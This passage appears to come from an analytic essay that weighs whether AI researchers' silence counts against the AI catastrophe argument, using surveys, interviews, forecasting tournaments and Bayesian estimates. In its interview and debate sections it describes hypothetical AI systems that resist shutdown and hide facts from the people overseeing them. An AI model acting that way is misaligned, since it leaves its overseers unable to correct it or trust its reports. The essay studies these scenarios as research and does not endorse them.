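Chalmers counted the economist Robin Hanson as a mild sceptic, but Hanson opens his commentary by agreeing with him. Hanson expects civilisation to have vastly greater mental capacities within a few centuries, but he thinks this follows from extending historical trends, with no need for a special argument about machines that design machines. The human population doubled roughly every hundred thousand years when people were foragers and every thousand years when they were farmers, and the industrial economy has doubled about every fifteen years. Another jump of that kind would make the economy double every few months.

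Hanson was also unimpressed by Chalmers's worries that superintelligent systems might compete with humans for resources or hold the wrong values. He saw both as familiar conflicts between generations, since older people have always worried that younger and more capable people will neglect them and abandon their values. He thought strongly enforcing retirement and bequest contracts would be a safer remedy than trying to prove that an AI's values will stay benign.

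Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored the timing. IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, which would add 90 points in 300 years. That gain is large, but far smaller than the difference between a mouse and a human. Chalmers saw no reason to expect economic and cultural growth to produce a difference that large within centuries either.

Whether or not Hanson is right, an expert could easily hold his view without ever writing about it. Someone who thinks the conclusion already follows from well-known trends has no reason to develop, endorse or refute a new argument for it. That person's silence is evidence that the argument adds little, but hardly any evidence that a premise is false. Hanson debated the subject with Yudkowsky online in 2008, but a colleague with the same opinion and less interest in the future would have stayed silent.

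### Explaining the argument to a hundred researchers

A better test would pick AI researchers at random, explain the argument to each and ask whether it works. Vael Gates came close to this in February and March 2022. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates talked to 97 AI researchers, choosing 92 at random from submissions to two leading machine-learning conferences and five on recommendation.

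The conversations lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates had researchers imagine an AI chief executive told to maximise profit, avoid exploiting people and not run out of money. Nobody knows how to translate such instructions fully into something a machine can optimise, so the AI may do something its designers did not intend. Gates then added that the AI might notice that its plans fail when people shut it down, and start leaving inconvenient facts out of its memos to them. After each step, Gates asked what the researcher thought of the claim that highly intelligent systems would behave like this and that this would be dangerous.

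| Response | The AI does not do what its designers intended | The AI resists being shut down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Called the argument valid at some point | 55 | 55 |
| Responded, but never called it valid | 40 | 36 |
| No usable response | 2 | 6 |

Nearly 60 per cent of those who responded to each argument accepted it. This count is generous because it includes any researcher who ever called the argument valid. Fifty-eight of the 95 people who responded to the first argument called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 must have called it both valid and invalid. Among academics who responded to both arguments, 44 per cent accepted both.

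Only about 40 of the 97 researchers had heard of AI alignment before. Of the 57 or so who had not, 30 (53 per cent) called the first argument valid, compared with roughly 62 per cent of the others. These 57 had said nothing about AI alignment because they did not know of it, at least by that name, and they split about evenly when somebody explained the problem. Nobody could have predicted from their earlier silence whether each of them would call the argument valid.

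Those who disagreed disputed particular premises. They expected the problem to be solved in the normal course of AI development, or thought that companies would test systems before releasing them, that nobody would give an AI such an objective, or that people would supervise it. They came up with these objections on the spot, and Gates found that most of them had not thought in much depth about the world more than fifty years ahead.

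The answers also varied by field, though the groups are very small. Of the computer-vision researchers, 62 per cent never accepted the first argument, compared with 31 per cent of the reinforcement-learning researchers. The latter train systems by rewarding them, so they have the most experience of systems that earn rewards in unintended ways. In the peer-review experiment described earlier, by contrast, reviewers were hardest on work close to their own.

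In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates reports that researchers who accepted the arguments tended to have more widely cited publications and to work at higher-ranked universities. The correlation with university rank was moderate, at 0.37, and Gates tested many such relationships without correcting for the number of tests. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that only marginal figures take the arguments seriously.

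Gates believes the risks are real and interviewed the researchers himself on a call, which probably made some of them more agreeable. Five or six months later, he asked 86 of them whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Of the 82 who replied, 51 per cent said yes, though the question did not specify a direction. Fifteen per cent said they had done something new at work as a result.

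Accepting the argument rarely made researchers want to work on alignment. Of the 55 who answered a question about working on it, 13 were potentially interested, and nearly all of those said they would first need to learn more or have a specific research question or some incentive. Gates mostly skipped this question with people who had rejected the arguments, so the true share of interested researchers is lower. Many researchers assumed that companies, governments or somebody else was handling the problem, as the volunteer's dilemma predicts.

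### Reading a summary

Grace and colleagues put a written argument to a much larger sample in their 2023 survey. Some respondents read a summary of an argument by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook. Russell points out that people's instructions to a machine leave out many things they care about, and that a powerful optimiser will often push those things to extremes if that helps it do what it was told. According to the summary, an advanced AI would give you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

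After reading the argument, 41 per cent of respondents called this a very important problem and another 13 per cent put it among the most important in the field. A majority thought it was harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports an earlier survey, conducted in 2016, that used the same questions. In that survey, 63 per cent of respondents thought Russell's problem less valuable to work on than other problems, and about 8 per cent thought it more valuable. A third considered it harder than other problems, compared with 57 per cent in 2023.

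A researcher who thinks a problem is very important and very hard, but no more worth working on than other problems, will probably carry on with their own research and never mention it. Many of the silent experts may have been in this position. That would not mean they had accepted an argument for catastrophe, because Russell's summary covers only the difficulty of giving AI systems the right goals, and a person can regard that as an important problem that engineers will eventually solve.

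Of these studies, only the reading experiment in Field's survey had a control group. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". They then read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and rated the statements again. Three texts were warnings: one by Russell, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy about technology in general, and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, which describes a dramatic near future. The fourth was a Wired article about AI that mentions neither AGI nor extinction.

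Eighty-seven people completed the reading. On average they became slightly more worried, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings raised worry no more than the Wired article did. If the argument were obviously good or obviously bad to anyone who looked at it, one might have expected their views to change. But only about 22 people read each text, and the reading took less than five minutes. If people's shifts on the five-point scale had a standard deviation of 0.8, comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.7 points or more, which is probably more than a magazine excerpt would produce.

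Some readers explained what they disliked. One complained of a naive extrapolation from a graph, adding that by the same logic transistors would eventually become smaller than the smallest meaningful length in physics. That objection applies to Aschenbrenner's forecast of rapid progress but does not address Russell's argument.

### Who is left at the end

People who believe the catastrophe argument often say that those who have really engaged with it tend to agree. The economist Philip Trammell has explained why this can happen even when an argument is bad. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes his central paragraphs.

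Trammell describes a person who hears a first round of arguments for an unusual claim and drops out if they seem weak. If they seem promising, the person raises objections and hears a second round in reply, and so on. How convincing each round seems depends on its real strength plus a random error. After a few rounds, most of the people still listening are believers, because only people persuaded by the earlier arguments heard the later ones.

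Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 researchers hear the first of three rounds. Two hundred are receptive to this kind of idea and have a 90 per cent chance of finding each round convincing. The other 800 have a 40 per cent chance. Anyone who finds a round unconvincing stops there.

| Round | Researchers who hear it | Researchers it convinces | Share convinced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1,000 | 500 | 50 per cent |
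| Second | 500 | 290 | 58 per cent |
| Third | 290 | 197 | 68 per cent |

Agreement rises with every round because the audience becomes more receptive, although no round is better than the one before. Receptive people make up a fifth of those who hear the first round and more than half of those who hear the third. Two thirds of the researchers who heard the whole case accept it, but if all 1,000 had heard it, fewer than 200 would have found every round convincing.

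A sound argument might do better, convincing 95 per cent of receptive people and 60 per cent of the others at every round. Of those who reached the third round, 73 per cent would accept it, compared with 68 per cent for the unsound argument. Someone who thought the argument 30 per cent likely to be sound, and then learned that one randomly chosen researcher who reached the third round accepted it, should therefore raise that estimate only to 32 per cent. If the researcher had been chosen from the original 1,000 and had heard all three rounds regardless, the estimate should rise to 43 per cent.

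The 803 researchers who dropped out rejected something, but hardly any of them would publish a paper about it. Trammell's process can therefore produce both the silence that sceptics point to and the agreement that believers point to. However, 500 of the dropouts judged only the first third of the case.

Trammell adds that when a case is a long chain of plausible steps, people reject it at different steps. Each objection then looks wrong to almost everyone who knows the reply to it, and believers feel very confident in the case. This fits the Chalmers symposium, where the three sceptics who gave detailed objections each attacked a different point. Their disagreement about where the argument fails is therefore little reason to think it succeeds.

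One commenter on *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* objects that if believers were simply the people who happened not to be dissuaded at any of several steps, one more good counterargument should change many of their minds, whereas in practice they are unusually hard to persuade. The commenter thinks lasting biases explain such groups better. The example above allows for this by giving 200 people a lasting inclination to agree, which makes the effect stronger.

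Another commenter spent about four years reading critics of the AI risk argument, including Hanson, and became more confident in the argument because the critics seemed to miss its main points. Noosphere89 accepts that bad criticism is some evidence for an argument, but thinks selection effects limit how much anyone can learn from it. If the people best able to refute an argument leave the discussion early, the published critics may be a poor sample of potential critics.

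### Which arguments get written down

On a forum for effective altruists, a forecaster who put the chance of AI doom at about 10 per cent made a related complaint, about the arguments rather than their audience. The forecaster said that a small and clever community has spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, and that no community of similar size has spent as long looking for arguments that it isn't. A member of the same forecasting group compared this with Christian apologetics. Christianity has far more full-time defenders than full-time opponents, so the published arguments will tend to favour it whether or not it is true. A neuroscientist or engineer who finds the AI argument absurd simply works on something else. Their first objection would probably be poor if they had to defend it, but after years of work it might match the best arguments that AI is dangerous.

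The group admitted that this test can mislead. Defenders of evolution have also compiled long lists of answers to creationists, and they are right.

A defender of the catastrophe argument replied that every widespread claim is subject to some selection. After decades of public dispute with many advocates on both sides, the defender argued, the main effect of selection is that a reader has to search a few minutes longer for the other side's best points. The extra effort matters a good deal when people are looking for the tenth argument but very little by the thousandth.

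This is a fair answer about objections that somebody has published, but a search engine cannot find objections that nobody has worked out. The sceptical side was less developed in academic writing for a long time. Torben Swoboda and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that scepticism had received little rigorous treatment and that prominent sceptics such as Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell made their case largely in the popular media, for instance by arguing that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

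### Sceptics who stayed to the end

The obvious remedy is to keep sceptics in the discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, did this for eight weeks in spring 2023 with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried participants were specialists in the subject, and most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events. The two groups exchanged arguments, questioned experts and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds.

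At the end, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12 per cent. Neither group had moved much towards the other. The institute found moderate evidence against the idea that they still disagreed because they had not engaged or had failed to understand each other.

These sceptics did not drop out. They heard the replies to their objections and stayed unconvinced. This is the best evidence that a careful person can examine the whole argument and reject it. It is weaker evidence about AI researchers, since most of the sceptics were generalists, and a record of accurate forecasts about the next year or two may not carry over to forecasts about the rest of the century. The worried participants also heard the sceptics' best objections, and most of them remained very worried.

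The groups agreed more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 30 per cent chance, and the median worried participant a 40 per cent chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Much of the disagreement was about speed. The sceptics expected powerful AI to arrive later and society to have time to adapt.

They struggled to find a near-term event that would settle the matter. One of the best candidates was whether independent evaluators would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even learning the answer to that question would, on average, close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap.

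### The literature after Cowen's challenge

When Cowen issued his challenge in April 2023, the journals contained little that either side could cite. Five months earlier, however, the philosopher David Thorstad had released a working paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022), criticising Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments for an intelligence explosion. The journal Philosophical Studies published a revised version eighteen months after the working paper (Thorstad 2024). Until then, anyone who searched only refereed journals would have counted him among the experts who had not responded to the arguments.

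Thorstad grants that AI may reach human level but disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. One of his five reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014 only because companies put in enough money and people to offset an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity. Thorstad expects self-improving AI to run into the same difficulty. His examples add data to McDermott's argument about a shrinking series. If each round of self-improvement yielded 20 per cent less than the one before, and the first gain were one unit, the total gain would never exceed five units.

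Another reason is that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of an algorithm without limit but can't speed up the rest, the algorithm becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad also warns against assuming that rapid growth will continue, and cites a 1960 model in which the world's population reaches infinity in 2026.

Thorstad became a little more cautious between the two versions. In the working paper he called the growth assumptions "implausible" and recommended "very low credence", while in the journal article he called them "undersupported" and recommended "low credence". He wrote both before AI systems were doing much AI research, and his evidence comes from research by humans. His criticism also doesn't apply to every catastrophe argument. Dung's version, for example, requires AI that can overpower humanity, which could also be developed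 more slowly.

In a 2024 article in Philosophical Studies, another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow, used decision theory, his specialty, to test the claim that power is useful for almost any goal. He considered what an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. Such an agent leans towards preserving its desires, leaving less to chance and keeping its options open, but Gallow found no general tendency to acquire resources or improve itself. These results partly support the claim, but he concluded that they support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

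The catastrophe argument gained refereed support in the same period. Dung's paper appeared in a journal, and in 2024 Science published an article by Bengio, Hinton and 23 others, including Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, on managing extreme risks from AI. The article is mostly about what governments and companies should do, so it is better evidence that eminent people took the risk seriously than that they had checked each premise.

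Much of the best thinking on both sides still appears outside journals. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) recalls setting aside a few weeks to decide what he thought about the risk and needing several months of reading and conversation. The ten hours in the earlier example of a busy researcher is therefore probably too low. The AI researcher Julian Togelius (2023) wrote on his blog that he did not find the scenario of runaway self-improvement believable, because it depends on very strong assumptions about what intelligence is and what it can do in the world. He also thinks predictions of AI doom are less concrete than those of nuclear war or pandemics. Togelius had examined the argument and rejected it, but a search of refereed papers would have missed his post as well as Nielsen's essay.

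Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give the most developed recent dissent in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). Like the worried side, they call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they do not assume that this ends in superintelligence, and they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks.

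These three have clearly read the arguments, and they name the steps they doubt. Their doubts are close to those of the superforecasters, who also expected society to have time to adapt. Two groups who studied the question at length and object to the same part of the argument are better evidence of a real weakness than three commentators who object to three different parts. But the objection is to the case for a fast catastrophe, and the dissenters themselves want governments to prepare by reforming institutions and making society more resilient.

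### Researchers who engaged late

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, had secure positions and more prestige than almost anyone in the field. They could have taken up the catastrophe argument at any time in the 2010s, but neither said much about it until 2023. Both have since explained why.

Hinton told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He had also assumed that computer models would have to become more like brains to get better. By early 2023 he suspected that digital systems might have a better design than brains, since thousands of copies of one model can each learn something different and share it immediately.

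Bengio knew of the argument well before he took it up. He wrote on his blog in August 2023 that he had read Russell's book on the subject and heard the case from one of his students, but had not taken it seriously enough. He too had thought that human-level AI was far off, and he found it hard to accept that work he had always considered good for humanity might be dangerous.

By these accounts, both men stayed silent because they rejected the premise that powerful AI was coming soon and so saw no urgent need to judge the rest of the argument, not because they had a refutation. An outsider in 2012 could reasonably have taken their silence as a sign that experts expected slow progress, but not as a sign that they had found a flaw in the claim that such systems would be hard to control. People tend to tidy up their reasons afterwards, and someone who has changed his mind may be too ready to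 describe his old opinion as a blind spot. But Hinton's explanation at least fits what most AI researchers were saying about timing in those years.

In *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020), the machine-learning theorist Shai Shalev-Shwartz and two colleagues asked of AI practitioners, "why aren't we scared?" They thought that practitioners either did not know about the alignment problem or did not seem to care, partly because the literature mixed up catastrophes that a system brings about strategically with those that it does not. They then defined the strategic kind formally and proved that most learning algorithms in use at the time do not have the problem. Four years later, Shalev-Shwartz co-wrote the *Science* article with Bengio and Hinton. The two positions are compatible, because the proof covers the algorithms of 2020 and the article is about what might come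 next.

LeCun examined the argument and rejected it. In a public Facebook discussion with Russell and Bengio in 2019, he argued that an AI would want to dominate people only if somebody built that drive into it. Russell replied that a machine told to fetch coffee already has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it cannot fetch the coffee if it is off. LeCun was not persuaded, and Field cites him as an expert who still puts the probability of catastrophe at effectively zero.

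## How far silence should lower credence: a worked estimate

The surveys, interviews and experiments each address one or two of the steps a sound argument would have to pass through to win public support. Multiplying the probabilities of all the steps gives a rough idea of what an outsider should conclude when no support appears. All the numbers in the model are illustrative. Some draw on surveys and others are guesses, so readers can replace any they disagree with and redo the calculation.

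### One researcher

A researcher publicly supports an argument only after meeting it, giving it a hearing, judging it favourably and deciding to speak.

| Step | If the argument is sound | If it is unsound | Evidence that bears on the number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meets the argument | 0.4 | 0.4 | 37 per cent of Field's respondents knew at least a little about instrumental convergence |
| Gives it a hearing | 0.25 | 0.25 | One in ten respondents told Grace and colleagues they had thought a great deal about smarter-than-human machines, which is a quarter of 40 per cent |
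| Judges it favourably | 0.7 | 0.2 | 58 per cent of those who answered Gates called the first argument valid at some point |
| Says so in public | 0.2 | 0.2 | No direct measure |

The chance of public support is 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.7 × 0.2, or 1.4 per cent, for a sound argument. For an unsound one it is 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.4 per cent.

No survey could supply the two figures for judging, because nobody knows for certain whether the catastrophe argument is sound. I chose 0.7 and 0.2 to be kind to the inference from silence, since they make experts who listen fairly good judges. The figure for speaking may be too high. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that 38 per cent of researchers in a 2023 survey gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, assuming that AI comes to outperform people at every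 task. Only hundreds of people signed that year's statement on extinction. (The same paper describes a "broad consensus" that misaligned AI is a significant threat, which is more than a survey in which 62 per cent gave a lower figure can support.)

One researcher's silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.986/0.996, or about 0.99. The silence counts against the argument, as Stephens's reasoning about absent evidence implies, but it lowers a credence of 30 per cent only to 29.8 per cent.

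Even this small effect depends on the model's assumption that critics say nothing. If researchers who reject the argument were as willing to say so as those who accept it, 2 per cent would speak whether or not the argument was sound, and the likelihood ratio of silence would be 1. I keep the assumption in what follows, which again favours the inference.

### A hundred researchers

If a hundred researchers are silent and their silences are independent, the ratio is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 0.37. Credence that the argument is sound then falls from 30 per cent to about 14 per cent. This is a large drop, given that on the model's numbers ninety of the hundred never considered the argument.

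Experts are rarely independent. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, list the usual reasons: experts in a field see the same data, have similar training, use the same methods and hear one another's opinions. They also give a formula for the damage, which they take from Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. If n experts are all correlated with one another to the same degree r, they are worth as much as

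n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent experts. When r is 0 this equals n, and when r is 1 it equals 1. With a hundred researchers and a correlation of 0.1, it is 100/10.9, or about nine. Nine independent silences lower a 30 per cent credence only to about 28. Asking more people hardly helps, because the formula can never give more than 1/r. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand researchers count as 9.9 and a million as ten.

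Asking people from different fields helps more. Suppose the hundred researchers come from five fields, twenty from each, with a correlation of 0.1 within each field and none between fields. They then count as about 34 independent researchers, and credence falls to 23 per cent. Broomell and Budescu describe a related result by Robin Hogarth, who found that a new adviser adds more by lowering a group's average correlation than by being the most accurate person available. If a few philosophers and security specialists had looked at the argument, their silence would therefore lower credence more than the silence of another fifty machine-learning researchers.

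A correlation of 0.1 is low compared with those in the studies Broomell and Budescu cite. In one, thirteen managers and sales staff at Time magazine used the same five pieces of information to forecast how many advertising pages the magazine would sell each year, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.6. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. At 0.6, a hundred experts count as fewer than two independent ones. But these figures are too high for this estimate, which depends on the correlation between the experts' errors, because good forecasters agree partly by being right.

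### Why the formula is only a rough guide

Clemen and Winkler mainly studied experts who estimate a quantity with normally distributed errors. A silence is a yes-or-no event, and in this model nearly everyone is silent whether or not the argument is sound. The formula can be very inaccurate in such a case.

Suppose there is an even chance that nobody in the field would publicly support an argument of this kind, whatever its quality. If the field is open to such arguments, researchers support sound ones 2.8 per cent of the time and unsound ones 0.8 per cent, so the average rates are unchanged. Silence from a hundred researchers now lowers credence that the argument is sound from 30 per cent to 24.

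A thousand silences leave the credence at 30 percent. If the field were open, even an unsound argument would almost certainly have found a supporter or two among a thousand researchers. Complete silence therefore shows that the field is closed, and researchers in a closed field stay silent about every argument. Beyond a certain point, additional silences make the evidence weaker, which the formula does not allow for. The correlation between any two researchers in this example is below 0.02, so a field can be closed even when the measured correlation is tiny.

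### Whether dependent opinions add anything

Philosophers disagree about how much weight dependent opinions deserve. Adam Elga called it "completely uncontroversial" that a further opinion should move people only to the extent that it is independent of opinions they have already counted. Thomas Kelly, who disagrees with Elga about much else, wrote that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence." Jennifer Lackey rejected this in 2013, arguing that people who rely on someone else's opinion have usually considered whether that person is reliable, and that this adds further support.

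In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett defends the common view against Lackey by giving a more exact account of dependence. On his account, one opinion depends on another if an observer could have predicted the second from the first. In one of his examples, a single person judges a chicken's sex from its head movements and millions of others judge it from its strut. Both methods are right 90 per cent of the time and nobody misapplies them. If the millions all say the chicken is male, their verdict is no stronger evidence than one person's, even if they have never met, because anyone who knew their method could have predicted that they would agree. The same is true of AI researchers who all follow the rule "ignore predictions of the end of the world".

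Barnett can accept much of what Lackey says about copying. If a student might have found a classmate unreliable and decided not to copy, then the copying gives an observer some evidence that the classmate is reliable. Similarly, a researcher who dropped the catastrophe argument after asking whether Andrew Ng was a good judge of it adds a little to the evidence from Ng's opinion, while one who would have followed Ng regardless adds nothing.

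Barnett counts two opinions as completely independent only if learning one would not change the probability of the other, whether we suppose the claim is true or suppose it is false. The hundred silences fail this test because the outsider does not know the inputs to the estimate, and they would fail it even if the researchers had no contact with one another. Suppose the outsider cannot decide whether 20 per cent of persuaded researchers would speak or only 2 per cent. After fifty silences the lower figure looks more likely, and so does silence from the next fifty, whether or not the argument is sound. This uncertainty alone means that a hundred silences lower credence to 23 per cent instead of 14.

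Mulligan, in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, doubts that complete independence ever occurs in real life and recommends a rule that allows for its absence. In the case of one other person, it is

new credence = old credence + λ(x − μ)

where x is the credence the other person reports, μ is what one expected to hear, and λ measures how much independent insight that person has. In Mulligan's example, a gambler is 80 per cent confident that a horse will win. A friend who uses the same method also says 80 per cent, which the gambler expected, so nothing changes. A third gambler uses a quite different method and would be expected to say 40 per cent. If that gambler says 80 too, and λ is 0.3, the first gambler's confidence should rise to 92 per cent.

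An outsider who starts with a credence of 30 per cent and accepts the model expects about 993 in every thousand researchers to be silent, so one more researcher's silence should change their credence very little.

*Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* (2022) calculates that when the dependence among a majority's members is moderate, the majority is still more likely to be right than its average member. This result would strengthen the inference from silence considerably if the silent researchers had taken a position on the question, but in the model nine tenths of them have not considered it.

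### What a few supporters are worth

Public support is much stronger evidence than silence in the model because it is rare. An expert is 3.5 times as likely to support the argument publicly if it is sound as if it is unsound (1.4 divided by 0.4). About 124 independent silences would cancel one independent supporter.

| Public supporters among 100 researchers | Likelihood ratio | Credence, starting from 30 per cent |
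| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.36 | 14 per cent |
| 1 | 1.3 | 36 per cent |
| 2 | 4.6 | 66 per cent |
| 3 | 16 | 87 per cent |

So 97 silent experts and three supporters can be good evidence for an argument, though a newcomer who looked only at the proportions would probably count them as evidence against it.

The hundred must be a group that the newcomer picked before looking for supporters. Three supporters among a thousand independent researchers would be strong evidence against the argument, because the model predicts fourteen if the argument is sound and four if it is not. People who collect lists of eminent supporters seldom say how many researchers they searched.

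Supporters can also agree because the same source influenced them. Scientific American describes how effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources to do the most good, has increasingly focused on AI as an existential threat to humanity. Three supporters who met the argument through the same reading group may provide little more evidence than one. Barnett describes a case where Beth invents an argument and persuades Chad. How much evidence Chad's agreement adds depends on how likely he was to accept a bad argument from Beth. If she is very charismatic, or he always agrees with her, it adds almost none.

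Selection weakens the evidence further, because the people still discussing an argument after several rounds tend to be those who were already receptive. Suppose a receptive researcher accepts 90 per cent of sound arguments and 70 per cent of unsound ones. That researcher's acceptance of an argument then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3 in favour of its being sound.

The same three supporters and 97 silences can therefore mean very different things:

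| How the three supporters count | Credence if the silences are independent | Credence if the silences have a correlation of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As three independent supporters | 87 per cent | 94 per cent |
| As one supporter | 36 per cent | 58 per cent |
| As three receptive supporters | 25 per cent | 45 per cent |

A sceptic who discounts the supporters because they move in the same circles, but counts every silence in full, will get a figure near the bottom of the middle column. A believer who counts every supporter in full and discounts the silences will get the figure at the top of the last column. If the supporters are receptive and count as one, and the silences are also correlated, credence is 33 per cent, close to where it started.

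### From the argument to the danger

Most people care about the argument because they want to know how worried to be about AI. The formula from Ord and colleagues carries a change in one over to the other. Suppose someone would put the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent if the argument were sound and at 3 per cent if it were not. At a credence of 30 per cent in the argument, the risk is

0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 3 = 8.1 per cent

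After a hundred independent silences, credence in the argument is about 14 per cent and the risk is about 5 per cent. If the silences have a correlation of 0.1, the risk is 7.8 per cent. Few precautions would be worth taking at a risk of 8 per cent but not at 5, so the inference from silence often matters less in practice than one would expect from the arguments about it.

The 3 per cent risk assigned if the argument is unsound may be too high. Holding it fixed assumes that the experts' silence is evidence about the danger only through its bearing on this one argument, but they may be silent because they know something reassuring about AI systems in general. If that possibility halves the 3 per cent, the risk after a hundred independent silences is 4 per cent instead of 5. On the other hand, Ord and colleagues point out that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that every argument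 for a conclusion is flawed. Someone who discounts one version of the catastrophe argument because experts are silent about it can therefore still be worried by another, unless the experts have ignored that one too.

### 2010, 2023 and 2026

The inputs so far roughly describe 2023. There is much less evidence for 2010 and 2026, so the numbers for those years are guesses. The figures for judging stay at 0.7 and 0.2 in all three years.

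| | 2010 | 2023 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meets the argument | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Gives it a hearing | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Says so if persuaded | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Credence after 100 independent silences | 29 per cent | 14 per cent | 0.02 per cent |
| The same with a correlation of 0.1 | 30 per cent | 28 per cent | 17 per cent |
| Share of supporters at which the evidence is neutral | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 125 | 1 in 17 |

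In 2010, experts' silence was almost no evidence against the argument, even assuming they had judged it independently. In a field of 5,000, two independent supporters would have offset the silence of all the others. Chalmers counted three AI researchers among his commentators who thought an intelligence explosion likely, though they were not predicting a catastrophe.

The 2023 column shows how heavily the interpretation of any count of supporters depends on the inputs. O'Donovan and colleagues found 165,226 different authors when they assembled their sample of AI papers. The neutral share, one in 125, is about 1,300 of them. The hundreds who signed the statement on extinction fall short of that, so on these inputs, and assuming independence, the count would be evidence against the argument. But nobody invited most of those authors to sign anything, so the chance that a persuaded researcher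 speaks may be lower than 20 per cent. If it is 5 per cent, the neutral share is one in 500, or about 330 people, and the same signatures might count in the argument's favour. No survey is precise enough to show which of these inputs is closer to the truth.

A hundred silences would be very damaging to the argument by 2026, but researchers are no longer silent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman 2026) collects some of their public estimates. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

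These three estimates rest on different assumptions, so averaging them would make no sense. They also come from the same small circle of companies, and Hubinger works on alignment for a living, so both discounts for supporters apply. The 1,171 employees who signed the July statement are a broader group. They would reach the neutral share of one in 17 if there were about 20,000 relevant experts or fewer. Whether they do depends on who counts as a relevant expert, and many signatories may have endorsed the policy without examining the argument.

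### What a firm believer in the inference must defend

Someone who thinks that silence comes close to refuting the argument has to defend, above all, the assumption that the silences are independent. On the 2023 inputs, 208 independent silences would lower credence from 30 per cent to 5, and a thousand would lower it to about one in 56,000. It is hard to believe that a thousand people's silence could be such strong evidence when only a hundred of them had considered the argument and most of those would have kept quiet even if persuaded.

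If the silences have a correlation of 0.1, a hundred of them lower credence to 5 per cent only if there is about a 38 per cent chance that a researcher meets the argument, gives it a hearing and would say so if persuaded. In the 2023 column that chance is 2 per cent. To reach 38 per cent with equal rates, each of the three steps would have to succeed about 72 per cent of the time. Rates that high may be realistic for physicists faced with a claim about cold fusion, which they can test in their own laboratories. I see no evidence that they were for AI researchers and the catastrophe argument in 2010 or 2023.

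The believer also needs experts to be good judges of this particular argument. If the experts who considered it would accept a sound version half the time and an unsound one 40 per cent of the time, credence would fall only to 26 per cent even if a hundred experts independently stayed silent.

A believer could support all of this by finding researchers in separate fields who had each read the argument and rejected it for their own reasons, but would then no longer need to argue from silence.
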